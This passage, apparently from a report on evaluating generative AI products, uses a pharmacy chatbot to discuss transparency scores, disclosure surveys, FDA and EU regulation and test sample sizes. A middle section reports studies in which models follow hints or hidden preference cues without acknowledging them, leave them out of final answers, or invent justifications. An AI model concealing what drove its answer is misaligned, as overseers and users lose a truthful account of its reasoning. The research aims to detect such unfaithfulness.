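The average rose and fell partly because the method changed. In 2024, companies could earn points by putting new information in their reports, and they did so on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and left only nine unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

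Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, although the new indicators may account for some of the drop. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. After the researchers showed companies their provisional scores and invited corrections, the average rose by almost ten points.

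The individual indicators are more useful than the total for anyone interested in testing. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests at release, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Four published results of risk tests at release, and only IBM's were repeatable. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores attract customers, while disclosing risks can lead to lawsuits.

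None of the 100 short definitions mentions rewordings or repeated runs, so a company could earn every point without revealing how many wordings it tried or how often the answers changed. A high score also doesn't mean that a product is safe. IBM scored 95 because it disclosed a great deal about its Granite 3.3 model, but that score is little evidence of how well Granite answers questions. The index covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

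Releasing a model for anyone to download doesn't guarantee transparency. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all did so and still scored in the bottom half of the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open source. Outsiders can test such a model as often as they like, but they can't rule out that the test questions were in its training data.

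### What different groups want to know

Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of disclosure, such as source citations, confidence indicators, privacy policies and independent audits. They then reported whether the AI tool they used offered each one. Twenty of the users also joined a focus group.

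| Group | Average importance (0 to 100) | Average availability | Current practice meets their needs "very well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 81.9 | 46.9% | 28% |
| Builders | 83.7 | 65.1% | 53% |
| Policymakers | 83.2 | 60.2% | 49% |

The researchers subtract availability from importance to get a gap, which is 35 points for users and roughly half that for builders. This is a little odd, since availability is a percentage of people and importance is a rating. But the three groups rated importance almost equally, so their gaps differ mostly because of availability.

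Availability here means what participants believed their tool offered, and many didn't know. For independent audits, the researchers excluded 121 participants from the calculation because they couldn't say. These beliefs still matter, because a disclosure is of little use to users who can't find it. Only 29% of users had heard of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its tests, compared with 73% of builders.

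For the pharmacy chain, the most useful result is that users wanted different disclosures for different kinds of question. When asked to choose three kinds of disclosure for an everyday question, 12% of users included a statement of what the tool should and shouldn't do, compared with 44% for a health question. All three groups also wanted to know how confident the system was in its answers, and among users this had the widest gap, at 55 points. The chain could partly meet that demand by using its own test results to mark the kinds of question on which answers changed with the wording. The survey can't show whether customers would value this, because its 13 options included benchmarks but not the stability of answers.

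### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. A pharmacist can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but not faithfulness, because a medically sound explanation can be unrelated to how the model arrived at its answer.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning can influence the answer because the model builds on the text so far, but only a test can show whether it did. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, although it may still describe the reasons correctly.

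*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a simple check in which evaluators cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer at once. If the answer to a ten-sentence argument is already fixed after the second sentence, the other eight may only justify a conclusion the model had already reached.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of single steps. Let V be the chance that the model reaches its final answer if it continues from just before a step, and let Q be the chance if it continues from just after. The step's *advantage* is

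A = Q − V.

The researchers estimated these chances by having small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each point in their solutions to mathematics problems. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same because both suggested there might be an earlier mistake. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but remained far from the best achievable result.

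A step with no advantage may still have been necessary. If the model would have written an equivalent step anyway, V already includes the benefit, and the difference is zero. The measure therefore can't show that a passage of reasoning contributed nothing to the answer. But it does give a pharmacist reason to be cautious when reading the chatbot's reasoning, because she can find medical errors in it but can't tell by reading which sentence led to the advice.

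### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate varied nearly as much with the kind of hint as with the model.

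| Hint | Answers that changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A label on the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

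The hints with the lowest rates are the ones pharmacy customers are most likely to type, such as "You told me last week that eight was fine" and "My sister's a nurse and she takes two of these."

These rates are inexact because they depend on how acknowledgement was graded. For the professor's opinion, using a model as the judge gave 53.9%, while a second method that accepted any matching phrase gave 97.3%. The reasoning therefore probably often mentioned the professor without citing the opinion as the reason for the answer.

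Young also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have changed by chance. If 6% did, and a third of those changed to the hinted option, chance would account for about 120 of the 650 cases in the first row. In those cases, the hint would not have influenced the answer, so there would be no influence to report in the reasoning.

A rough keyword count found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the information, though brevity could also explain part of it, since a final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Because customers usually see only the final answer, a company that tests explanations should in either case test the text its customers will read.

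An assistant that uses tools also receives cues that its user never typed. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model a cue about the user's preferences, such as her being politically conservative or an expert in the subject. The cue appeared either in her message or in a tool's output, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails and notes. They checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

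If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the share that follow it without any record is

F × (1 − R).

With F at 50% and R at 40%, that is 30% of all answers. In all 15 models, R was lower when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The difference between user and tool was 8 points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning barely changed R.

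Each preference had only two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's side without the cue. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position when it saw no cue. Following a preference can also be appropriate, such as using simpler words for a beginner. But if the pharmacy's assistant reads a customer's emails and then recommends a cheaper product, an inspector who relies on the assistant's reasoning may never learn that the emails influenced the recommendation.

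### Two wordings, two answers, two explanations

Suppose the tester asks the chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" It answers yes, and explains that ibuprofen acts on pain while the tablets act on the blood vessels, so the two don't interfere. She then asks, "I'm on tablets for blood pressure. Is ibuprofen OK?" This time it answers no, and explains that ibuprofen can make the body retain salt and water, which raises blood pressure and can weaken some tablets. Both explanations are short, clear and confidently worded.

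An evaluator runs each of two wordings 20 times. The model answers yes 16 times to the first and five times to the second. If wording had no effect, a difference this large would occur about once in 800 tests, so she can rule out chance as the main cause.

- At least one of the answers is wrong, because the facts are the same in both questions. The explanations can't settle which, so a pharmacist has to. She would side with the second, and would want to know which tablets the customer takes.
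- Neither explanation is complete. Only the wording differs between the two questions, so whatever made yes more likely in one of them must involve the wording, which neither explanation mentions.
- Wording is not the whole cause either. The first question still got four noes, and chance in the sampling decided between those and the 16 yeses.

If a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question about ibuprofen, and neither explanation mentions the wording, an evaluator can't conclude that the model settled on an answer and then invented a reason. Each wording may have made a different fact about ibuprofen more likely to come up, and that fact could then have led to the answer. Each explanation would then be a fair account of its own run, except that it leaves out the effect of the wording.

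In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. A model that answers no to both has contradicted itself, although the questions are not rewordings of each other, since their right answers are opposite. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It answered the first question by comparing hemispheres, but for the second it argued that "south of" means little for places so far apart.

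The researchers counted a pair only if the contradiction was frequent and fitted a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, on 0.04%, or two pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a change in wording might alter which facts a model recalls, but they think it more likely that the models invented justifications, partly because some models kept their facts for one question and altered them for the other. All these models are now old, and the low rates for the better ones suggest that this fault had already become rare on simple comparisons.

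A model's explanation sometimes hardly changes when its answer does. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training, under two sets of instructions. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim under one set and rejected it under the other. The reasoning in these pairs had a similarity score of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the answer stayed the same and 0.14 for unrelated answers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about a Japanese astronomer before partly accepting the claim that he was a politician in one case and rejecting it in the other.

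Some of that similarity is unavoidable because two texts about the same astronomer will share many words. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" before comparing the texts, and those phrases may have contained the real reason for a decision. The result still points to a risk in checking explanations by confirming their facts, since the facts can all be right and support neither answer.

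If the chatbot gives its reasons before its answer and the tester can supply the start of a reply, she can also test whether the explanation affects the answer. She takes the explanation from a run that ended in yes, places it after the second wording, and lets the model finish the reply 20 times. If the number of yeses rises from 5 to 17, the explanation can change the answer. If it stays near 5, the explanation has little effect, and she should give it little weight as an account of what caused the answer.

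### What interpretability can supply before a release

*Interpretability* research looks for the reasons for a model's output inside the model instead of in its text. One method, *probing*, trains a small program to predict something from the numbers in the model's hidden states. Arcuschin and colleagues used probes to look for the lean towards yes or no, and found it partly present before the reasoning began. A developer could also use probes to check whether a brand name in a question makes the model more likely to recommend that brand. A probe shows only that the information is in the hidden states, so an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

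*Steering*, one such intervention, adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden states to push it towards some behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports an attempt to use steering to make models acknowledge the cues they use. On a set of difficult science questions, the overall rate of acknowledgement changed substantially in only one model, Gemma-3 12B. Steered models still used cues without acknowledging them, at rates from about 19% to 77% depending on the model and the cue. More acknowledgement isn't always an improvement, because a steered model may mention a cue that did not affect its answer.

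Before a release, these methods can test a specific suspicion and sometimes confirm it. They can't yet provide a complete, verified explanation for whichever answer a customer questions, or show how often such explanations are wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the standardised data needed to track progress in explainability does not exist. If a developer reports that its interpretability team found nothing wrong, a regulator has to ask which faults the team looked for, and whether its method had detected those faults in a model where someone had planted them.

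Probing and steering also require access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial services don't provide. The pharmacy chain can still change one thing in a prompt at a time and record what happens to the answer. These tests often provide the most reliable evidence it can get about what causes an answer to change.

### Objections to asking for disclosure and reasons

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists placed too much trust in the charts from two popular explanation tools and misused them. Customers have less information for judging an answer. Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Generative AI in Medicine* that patients find it hard to tell when to trust information that is plausible but inaccurate.

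This is a good reason to test explanations before offering them. The chain could show one group of volunteers a wrong answer with its explanation, and another group the same answer alone. If 65% of the first group accept it and 50% of the second, the explanation does harm. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 170 people in each group. The chain could also replace the model's account of its reasons with the passage in the medicine leaflet that supports the answer. The model may not have used that passage to produce the answer, but a customer can check whether the two agree. Users in the survey also wanted sources most for an everyday question, with 72% choosing them.

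Companies object that disclosure can expose trade secrets, help attackers or spoil a test by letting developers train on its questions. They may also disclose only what flatters them. The risk to a test is real, but the chain could publish its method, scoring rule and a sample of prompts, and show the rest to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Selective disclosure is easier to spot when someone else writes the list of questions for companies to answer, because readers can see which ones were left blank.

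Wan and colleagues note that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. The eight include Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. Wan and colleagues also argue that the wide range of scores shows that secrecy is largely a choice. That argument is weaker for the biggest developers. IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which may reward openness, and a company facing more lawsuits over its training data has more to lose by describing that data.

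The most serious objection, which is largely right, is that results matter more than reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. If a chatbot gives safe advice in 99.99% of realistic conversations, its customers are better off than with a product that gives good explanations but fails twice as often. Stated reasons are not reliable enough to make up for a poor failure rate, and a company should not offer them as a substitute for a good one.

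A model's reasons still matter when its results are a poor guide. The X-ray model that had learned to spot chest drains performed well until it was tested on X-rays without drains, and only someone who asked what it was detecting could have predicted the drop in performance. Reasons also matter when a customer wants to challenge a refusal, or when nobody will know for years whether the advice was good.

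An explanation is part of the product's output, so its errors should count toward the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a customer that she can take a particular painkiller, but adds that no painkiller affects blood pressure. A test that checks only whether she can take that painkiller would pass this answer. But she may later rely on the false explanation and buy ibuprofen, which can raise blood pressure, without asking anyone.

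## Fitting the test plan to the use

A false claim about painkillers and blood pressure is a serious fault in a pharmacy's chatbot but trivial in a program that writes dialogue for hospital dramas. Testers can't decide which errors count, or how many are acceptable, until someone states what the product is for.

A product's *intended use* is the purpose, users and setting for which a company offers it. In US law, it determines whether software is a medical device. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The definition excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with disease. A chatbot for winding down after work is therefore probably not a medical device,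 but it would be if the company offered it as a treatment for anxiety disorder.

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health, while tens of thousands of mental health apps were on the market. The agency acknowledges that users may not know the difference between these apps and authorised devices. A company can sometimes avoid scrutiny just by describing its product differently, so an evaluator should compare the description with how customers use the product.

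### From the intended use to the numbers

Suppose the pharmacy chain offers its chatbot as a source of information about non-prescription medicines for adults at home. The test prompts should be questions these adults ask, including the brand names and spelling mistakes they use. The users can't be expected to notice a wrong dose. The requirements include giving the right maximum dose and asking what other medicines the user takes. A program can check the maximum dose against a leaflet, but someone qualified has to judge whether the chatbot asked the right questions, so the plan needs pharmacists' time as well as computing time.

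The tolerable failure rate also follows from the use. If customers ask N questions a year, the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a share p of them, and a share h of those answers leads to harm, the expected number of people harmed is N × p × h. If the company will accept at most H cases a year, then

p ≤ H / (N × h).

If a chatbot answers a million questions a year, one in 200 dangerous answers causes harm, and the limit is one case of harm a year, then the rate of dangerous answers, p, can be at most 1 in 5,000. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 15,000 independent tests without a failure to rule out a higher rate. If pharmacists used the same chatbot and caught 90% of its dangerous answers, the share of dangerous answers that cause harm, h, would fall to 1 in 2,000. The limit on p would then be 1 in 500, and about 1,500 independent tests without a failure would be enough.

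The least certain number here is h, because nobody knows in advance how many customers will follow bad advice. If h is three times the estimate, the tester needs 45,000 clean tests. Statistics can't settle the choice of H, which depends partly on what customers would do without a chatbot. They search the web or misread the packet, and if that harms three people per million questions, insisting that the chatbot harm no more than one per million could delay a product that would make them safer. In *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's information security agency, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025) likewise expect the acceptable risk to vary with the application and its users, and they warn that some risk will remain whatever countermeasures a company takes.

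### What the FDA's advisers recommended

Medicine has the most developed public discussion of how to match tests to uses. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met for the first time in November 2024 to discuss devices built on generative AI. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members wanted companies to begin by describing specific uses, where care takes place, what training users need and whether a person checks the output.

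They recommended measuring *repeatability* (whether a device gives consistent results under the same conditions) and *reproducibility* (whether it does so when conditions change). They also asked for the rate and severity of errors, the corrections made, and the results of stress tests and unusual cases. The right measure of accuracy depends on the use. For a device that diagnoses a disease, it would generally include *sensitivity*, the share of ill people it identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. In *Generative AI*, a report on the meeting, Craven (2024) adds that members wanted the FDA to examine how temperature settings affect responses.

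The committee considered human involvement essential to safety, but it also worried that people would rely too much on devices that seem human. A person who relies too much on a device is less likely to catch its errors. Members therefore recommended monitoring how well people and devices work together after release. They thought users might need to know that they are using generative AI and that its output may not be repeatable. They also wanted companies to include their monitoring plans in the evidence they submit before release.

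The advice sensibly links the amount of evidence to the risk, but it gives no thresholds, such as an acceptable error rate for a chatbot that advises parents. Members also recognised that a company may struggle to supply some of this information when another company trained the model.

At the same meeting, Aldo Badano, who leads an FDA research division, described three ways to evaluate generative AI. The minutes, published as the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024), record the strengths and weaknesses of each.

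| Strategy | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Allows comparisons on large, standard datasets | A model can become too closely fitted to those datasets |
| Expert evaluation | Adapts to the case and is clinically relevant | Takes a lot of time and is subjective |
| Model-based evaluation | Automates the assessment | Needs careful oversight, for example to prevent leakage between models |

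Leakage could occur if the judge and the device were built on the same model, because the judge might then accept the device's typical mistakes.

Another speaker, Pranav Rajpurkar, explained why automated scoring has to suit the use. Common measures of text similarity don't capture medical meaning, such as the difference between "There is a fracture" and "There is no fracture". His team developed measures that account for negation and anatomy, and one that grades errors by clinical significance. He also reported that experts' reports were often preferred to generated ones, especially for abnormal cases, although generated drafts saved radiologists time.

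### The FDA's two measures of risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. The first axis is what the function does, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. Unlike the scales of autonomy for agents, it distinguishes between kinds of advice as well as kinds of action. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account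 by a consultancy, includes these examples from the FDA's paper.

| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A company can't lower its product's position on the scale by adding a disclaimer. If a chatbot tells a customer to double her insulin, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the instruction less directive. The FDA is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk, since patients are less able to check the output. A conversation that starts with general information can drift into instructions, so testers would need to examine realistic conversations from start to finish. Telling every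 user to go to hospital would also count as a failure.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the probability of harm depends on both how often the output is wrong and how often a wrong output gets past everyone who could stop it. The activity axis mostly reflects how often wrong outputs get through. Wording sensitivity affects how often the output is wrong, which only testing can reveal. Two chatbots could therefore occupy the same place on the grid even if only one of them changes its advice every time a question is reworded.

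### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

Medical schools examine students' knowledge and skills, supervise their early practice and check their performance later, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. The FDA is considering a similar *competency-based* approach, in which a company would first benchmark its device and then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. According to the paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the target of evaluation is the final product as configured for users, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

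The proposed benchmarks have ten elements. Three concern safety, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose and admits uncertainty. Four cover clinical skill, such as calculating doses and asking follow-up questions. Two cover how well performance holds up across conditions and groups of patients, and the last covers agents that carry out several steps. One element includes repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in the order of information and long conversations, so the evidence would cover sensitivity to wording. Companies would set their methods and pass marks in advance. Anyone judging the answers, and any model used as a judge, would have to be independent of the company and the model's developer.

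The analogy with doctors is imperfect because examiners can assume that a student who calculates a child's dose correctly will still do so when the question is worded differently. The experiments on rewording show that this assumption is risky for a language model, so a device needs to be tested on many more versions of each question than a student does. There is still little evidence on how rewording affects medical answers.

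The FDA lists five methods for the second stage, in increasing order of rigour and exposure to patients. The pharmacy chain could apply them as follows.

| Method | What the pharmacy chain would do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the chatbot on questions that customers emailed last year | How customers would reply to the chatbot |
| Shadow deployment | Have the chatbot draft answers to live questions, but hide them from customers | Whether customers would understand and follow the answers |
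| Standardised patients | Have trained actors play customers with set symptoms | Wordings and situations that nobody thought to script |
| Clinician adjudication | Have pharmacists judge its answers to real cases | Faults that pharmacists also tend to overlook |
| Prospective study | Let customers use it under a study plan and follow what happens to them | Very rare harms, unless the study is enormous |

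Not every device would need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The choice between them could decide the result. Suppose a typical pharmacist handles 97% of difficult questions safely by the panel's standard, and the chatbot handles 98%. The chatbot then does better than the typical pharmacist but still falls short of the panel's standard on one question in 50.

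### How people responded

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, a news item from a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. It warns that rules badly calibrated in either direction could delay useful products or discourage investment.

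*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. Formal policy may be years away. After a similar paper on AI in 2019, the agency took two years to produce an action plan and longer to issue the key guidance.

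Lenz makes the more basic objection that a company has to know what its device should do before it can set a pass mark, and that the FDA doesn't explain how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. This is the test oracle problem again. A clinician's judgement helps with individual answers, but the company still has to decide which kinds of mistake its product may make and how often.

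### The duty to test in Europe, and Singapore's voluntary guide

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose as the use the company describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a company that advertises such a system for medical advice must test it for that use.

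The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Article 9 sets no failure rates, so each company still has to justify its own.

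Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers must document how they tested a model and give information to the companies that build on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce risks that could spread across society, and their tests must include deliberate attacks. These duties depend on what the model can do and how widely it could cause harm, because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose on which to base a threshold.

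Singapore relies on voluntary guidance. Its *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*, which a government agency released as a draft in 2025, addresses finished applications and begins with four common risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of private data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A shared list gives a small company a starting point. But the pharmacy's chatbot could pass tests for all four risks and still fail to ask about other medicines, so testing also needs to cover the failures specific to the use.

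### One model in three products

Suppose one company builds a recipe assistant, a patient information service and a purchasing agent on the same model. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | Recipe assistant | Patient information service | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Helps adults cook at home | Answers adults' questions about common medicines | Reorders household goods for up to £50 |
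| Rewordings to try | "Nut-free", "no nuts", "my son can't have nuts", and an allergy mentioned five messages earlier | Misspelt drug names, brand names, vague symptoms and a relative's mistaken advice | "Find", "get" and "sort out", and requests for "the usual" |
| Failures that count | A forbidden ingredient, unsafe cooking advice or a recipe that doesn't work | A dangerous dose, a missed emergency or needless alarm | A wrong item, a duplicate order or a purchase nobody requested |
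| Sample size | 400 ordinary requests and 3,000 involving allergies | 16,700 questions | 4,700 simulated orders |
| Qualitative checks | Cooks try 20 recipes, and a dietitian reads 50 conversations | Three pharmacists read 200 conversations and the explanations in them | Testers read the logs, list irreversible actions and plant wrong orders for customers to catch |
| Release condition | At most 12 ordinary failures and no allergy failures | No confirmed dangerous answers, and no serious finding left unresolved | At most one wrong purchase, and a payment system that blocks anything over £50 |

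The recipe assistant has two sample sizes because some of its failures are much more serious than others. A 5% failure rate is tolerable for ordinary requests, where a failure usually means a flat cake, and a test with twelve failures in 400 requests is enough to rule out a rate that high. A forbidden ingredient could kill someone, so the table sets a limit of 1 in 1,000 for requests involving allergies. These tests take fairly little work because a program can compare most ingredients with a list of allergens.

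The patient service needs more tests than the 15,000 calculated earlier because a model judge marks its answers first and can miss dangerous ones. Suppose the judge catches 90% of dangerous answers and a pharmacist reads everything it flags. With no confirmed failures in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(0.9n), so a bound of 1 in 5,000 requires about 16,700 tests. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the pharmacist has about 330 to read, which takes five and a half hours at one a minute. If the judge catches only 70% of dangerous answers, the bound for the same number of tests rises to about 1 in 3,900.

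For the purchasing agent, a program can compare each simulated basket with the correct one. Testers do not need to sample outputs to check the spending limit, because the payment system enforces it and engineers can check that system's code.

The rewordings in the table don't count towards the sample sizes, which refer to independent questions or orders.

The same reply can be right in one product and wrong in another. "I'm not sure, so please ask a pharmacist" may be the best answer the patient service can give, but it is useless to someone asking how long to boil an egg. If the purchasing agent gives that reply, the order is left unfinished, which is annoying but much better than buying the wrong medicine.

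Uses can also overlap. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride, or table salt. It recommended sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his doctors repeated the question, ChatGPT suggested bromide again without warning that it was toxic. The chemical name may have mattered, because bromide can replace chloride in some non-food uses. A tester of the recipe assistant should therefore ask for substitutes for both "salt" and "sodium chloride". The tests should also cover customers with kidney disease, for whom common salt substitutes containing potassium can be dangerous.

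### Models without a single use

The developer of the model behind these three products can't write one table for it, because the same model may also draft contracts, mark homework and control a web browser. This seems to undermine the whole approach, since it is hard to define an expected-use distribution for a product with so many uses.

The difficulty is smaller for models that replace earlier ones. By replaying past conversations, OpenAI showed that a developer can sample how people use a general chatbot, even though nobody chose that pattern of use. A developer can also estimate and publish a separate failure rate for each common use, such as coding or health questions. It can test for dangerous abilities without knowing how often anyone will use them, because helping with even one biological weapon would be unacceptable. The pharmacy chain still couldn't learn from any of this how often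 its own chatbot will fail, because the chain adds its own instructions and data and has its own customers.

People may use a product for purposes other than its stated one. At the FDA's committee meeting, Peter Elkin, who heads a university department of biomedical informatics, warned that AI models "can do a lot more than they're being tested to do", as Craven reports. He suggested that the committee should at some point discuss banning *off-label* uses, which the FDA hasn't approved, or monitoring them closely after release. Thomas Maddox, a professor of medicine, replied that the FDA makes sure a drug or device is safe and effective for a particular use, then lets clinicians use it as they see fit. He thought that dictating use would be impractical and outside the agency's proper role.

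Maddox's reply works best for products used by clinicians, but Elkin has the better case on patient-facing products. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has training, knows the patient and is responsible for the decision. A customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about her dog's medicine has none of these safeguards and may not realise that her question falls outside the chatbot's intended use. Maddox also objected mainly to dictating how products are used, which monitoring would not require.

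A rough calculation shows why untested uses matter. Suppose 5% of questions to the patient service are outside its intended use, and it declines 95% of them. It then gives untested kinds of answers to 0.25% of all questions. If a tenth of those answers are dangerous, they amount to 0.025% of all questions, more than the 0.02% the company allowed for the whole service. Testers should therefore include out-of-scope questions and measure how often the product declines them, and also count refusals of legitimate questions.

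A company can also confine the model to a small part of the product. Innolitics gives the example of UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol lies behind it. Testers can check a fixed protocol much more thoroughly than open-ended medical advice, although they still have to test whether the model passes the patient's words to the protocol correctly.

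### Who should test what

The developer and the product maker can each run tests that the other can't. The developer has access to the training data, the model's internal numbers and evidence from many customers. The pharmacy chain has its instructions, medicine leaflets and knowledge of local customers. Alt and colleagues count people who configure a model for a particular use as developers, which would include the chain.

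In the FDA's discussion paper, the manufacturer of the finished device has to evaluate it, even if another company supplies the model. To help, the FDA suggests a voluntary *master file*, in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information for manufacturers to refer to. Innolitics says the file could include training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. The scheme depends on cooperation from developers, and the FDA recognises that they have limited incentive to disclose this information. Large customers could create an incentive by refusing to buy from developers that don't disclose it.

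*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The advisory committee preferred to share responsibility among manufacturers, health systems and professionals. Manufacturers do know most about the tool, but only a hospital can see whether its night staff are approving every suggestion without reading it. Shared responsibility works only if someone writes down who checks what. Otherwise, the developer and the hospital may each assume that the other is testing the paraphrases.

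The pharmacy chain also needs to know when the developer changes the model. Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. A test of 500 independent questions would reveal a large rise in common faults. But if dangerous answers rose from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, each nightly run would still have a 37% chance of producing none. A contract that requires notice of changes, or lets the chain keep the old version, protects better against rare failures.

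### Staged release and monitoring

Even a good test plan leaves a company uncertain about rare failures, untested uses and the behaviour of real customers. The pharmacy chain can use a *staged release*, offering the chatbot to a few customers first and adding more as evidence accumulates. The FDA's advisers discussed a similar interim phase before large-scale use.

Close supervision at the start limits how many failures occur before anyone notices. If reviewers read a share s of conversations and recognise a share d of the failures they read, each failure has a chance s × d of being caught. The average number of failures up to and including the first one caught is therefore

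1 / (s × d).

Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous answers they read.

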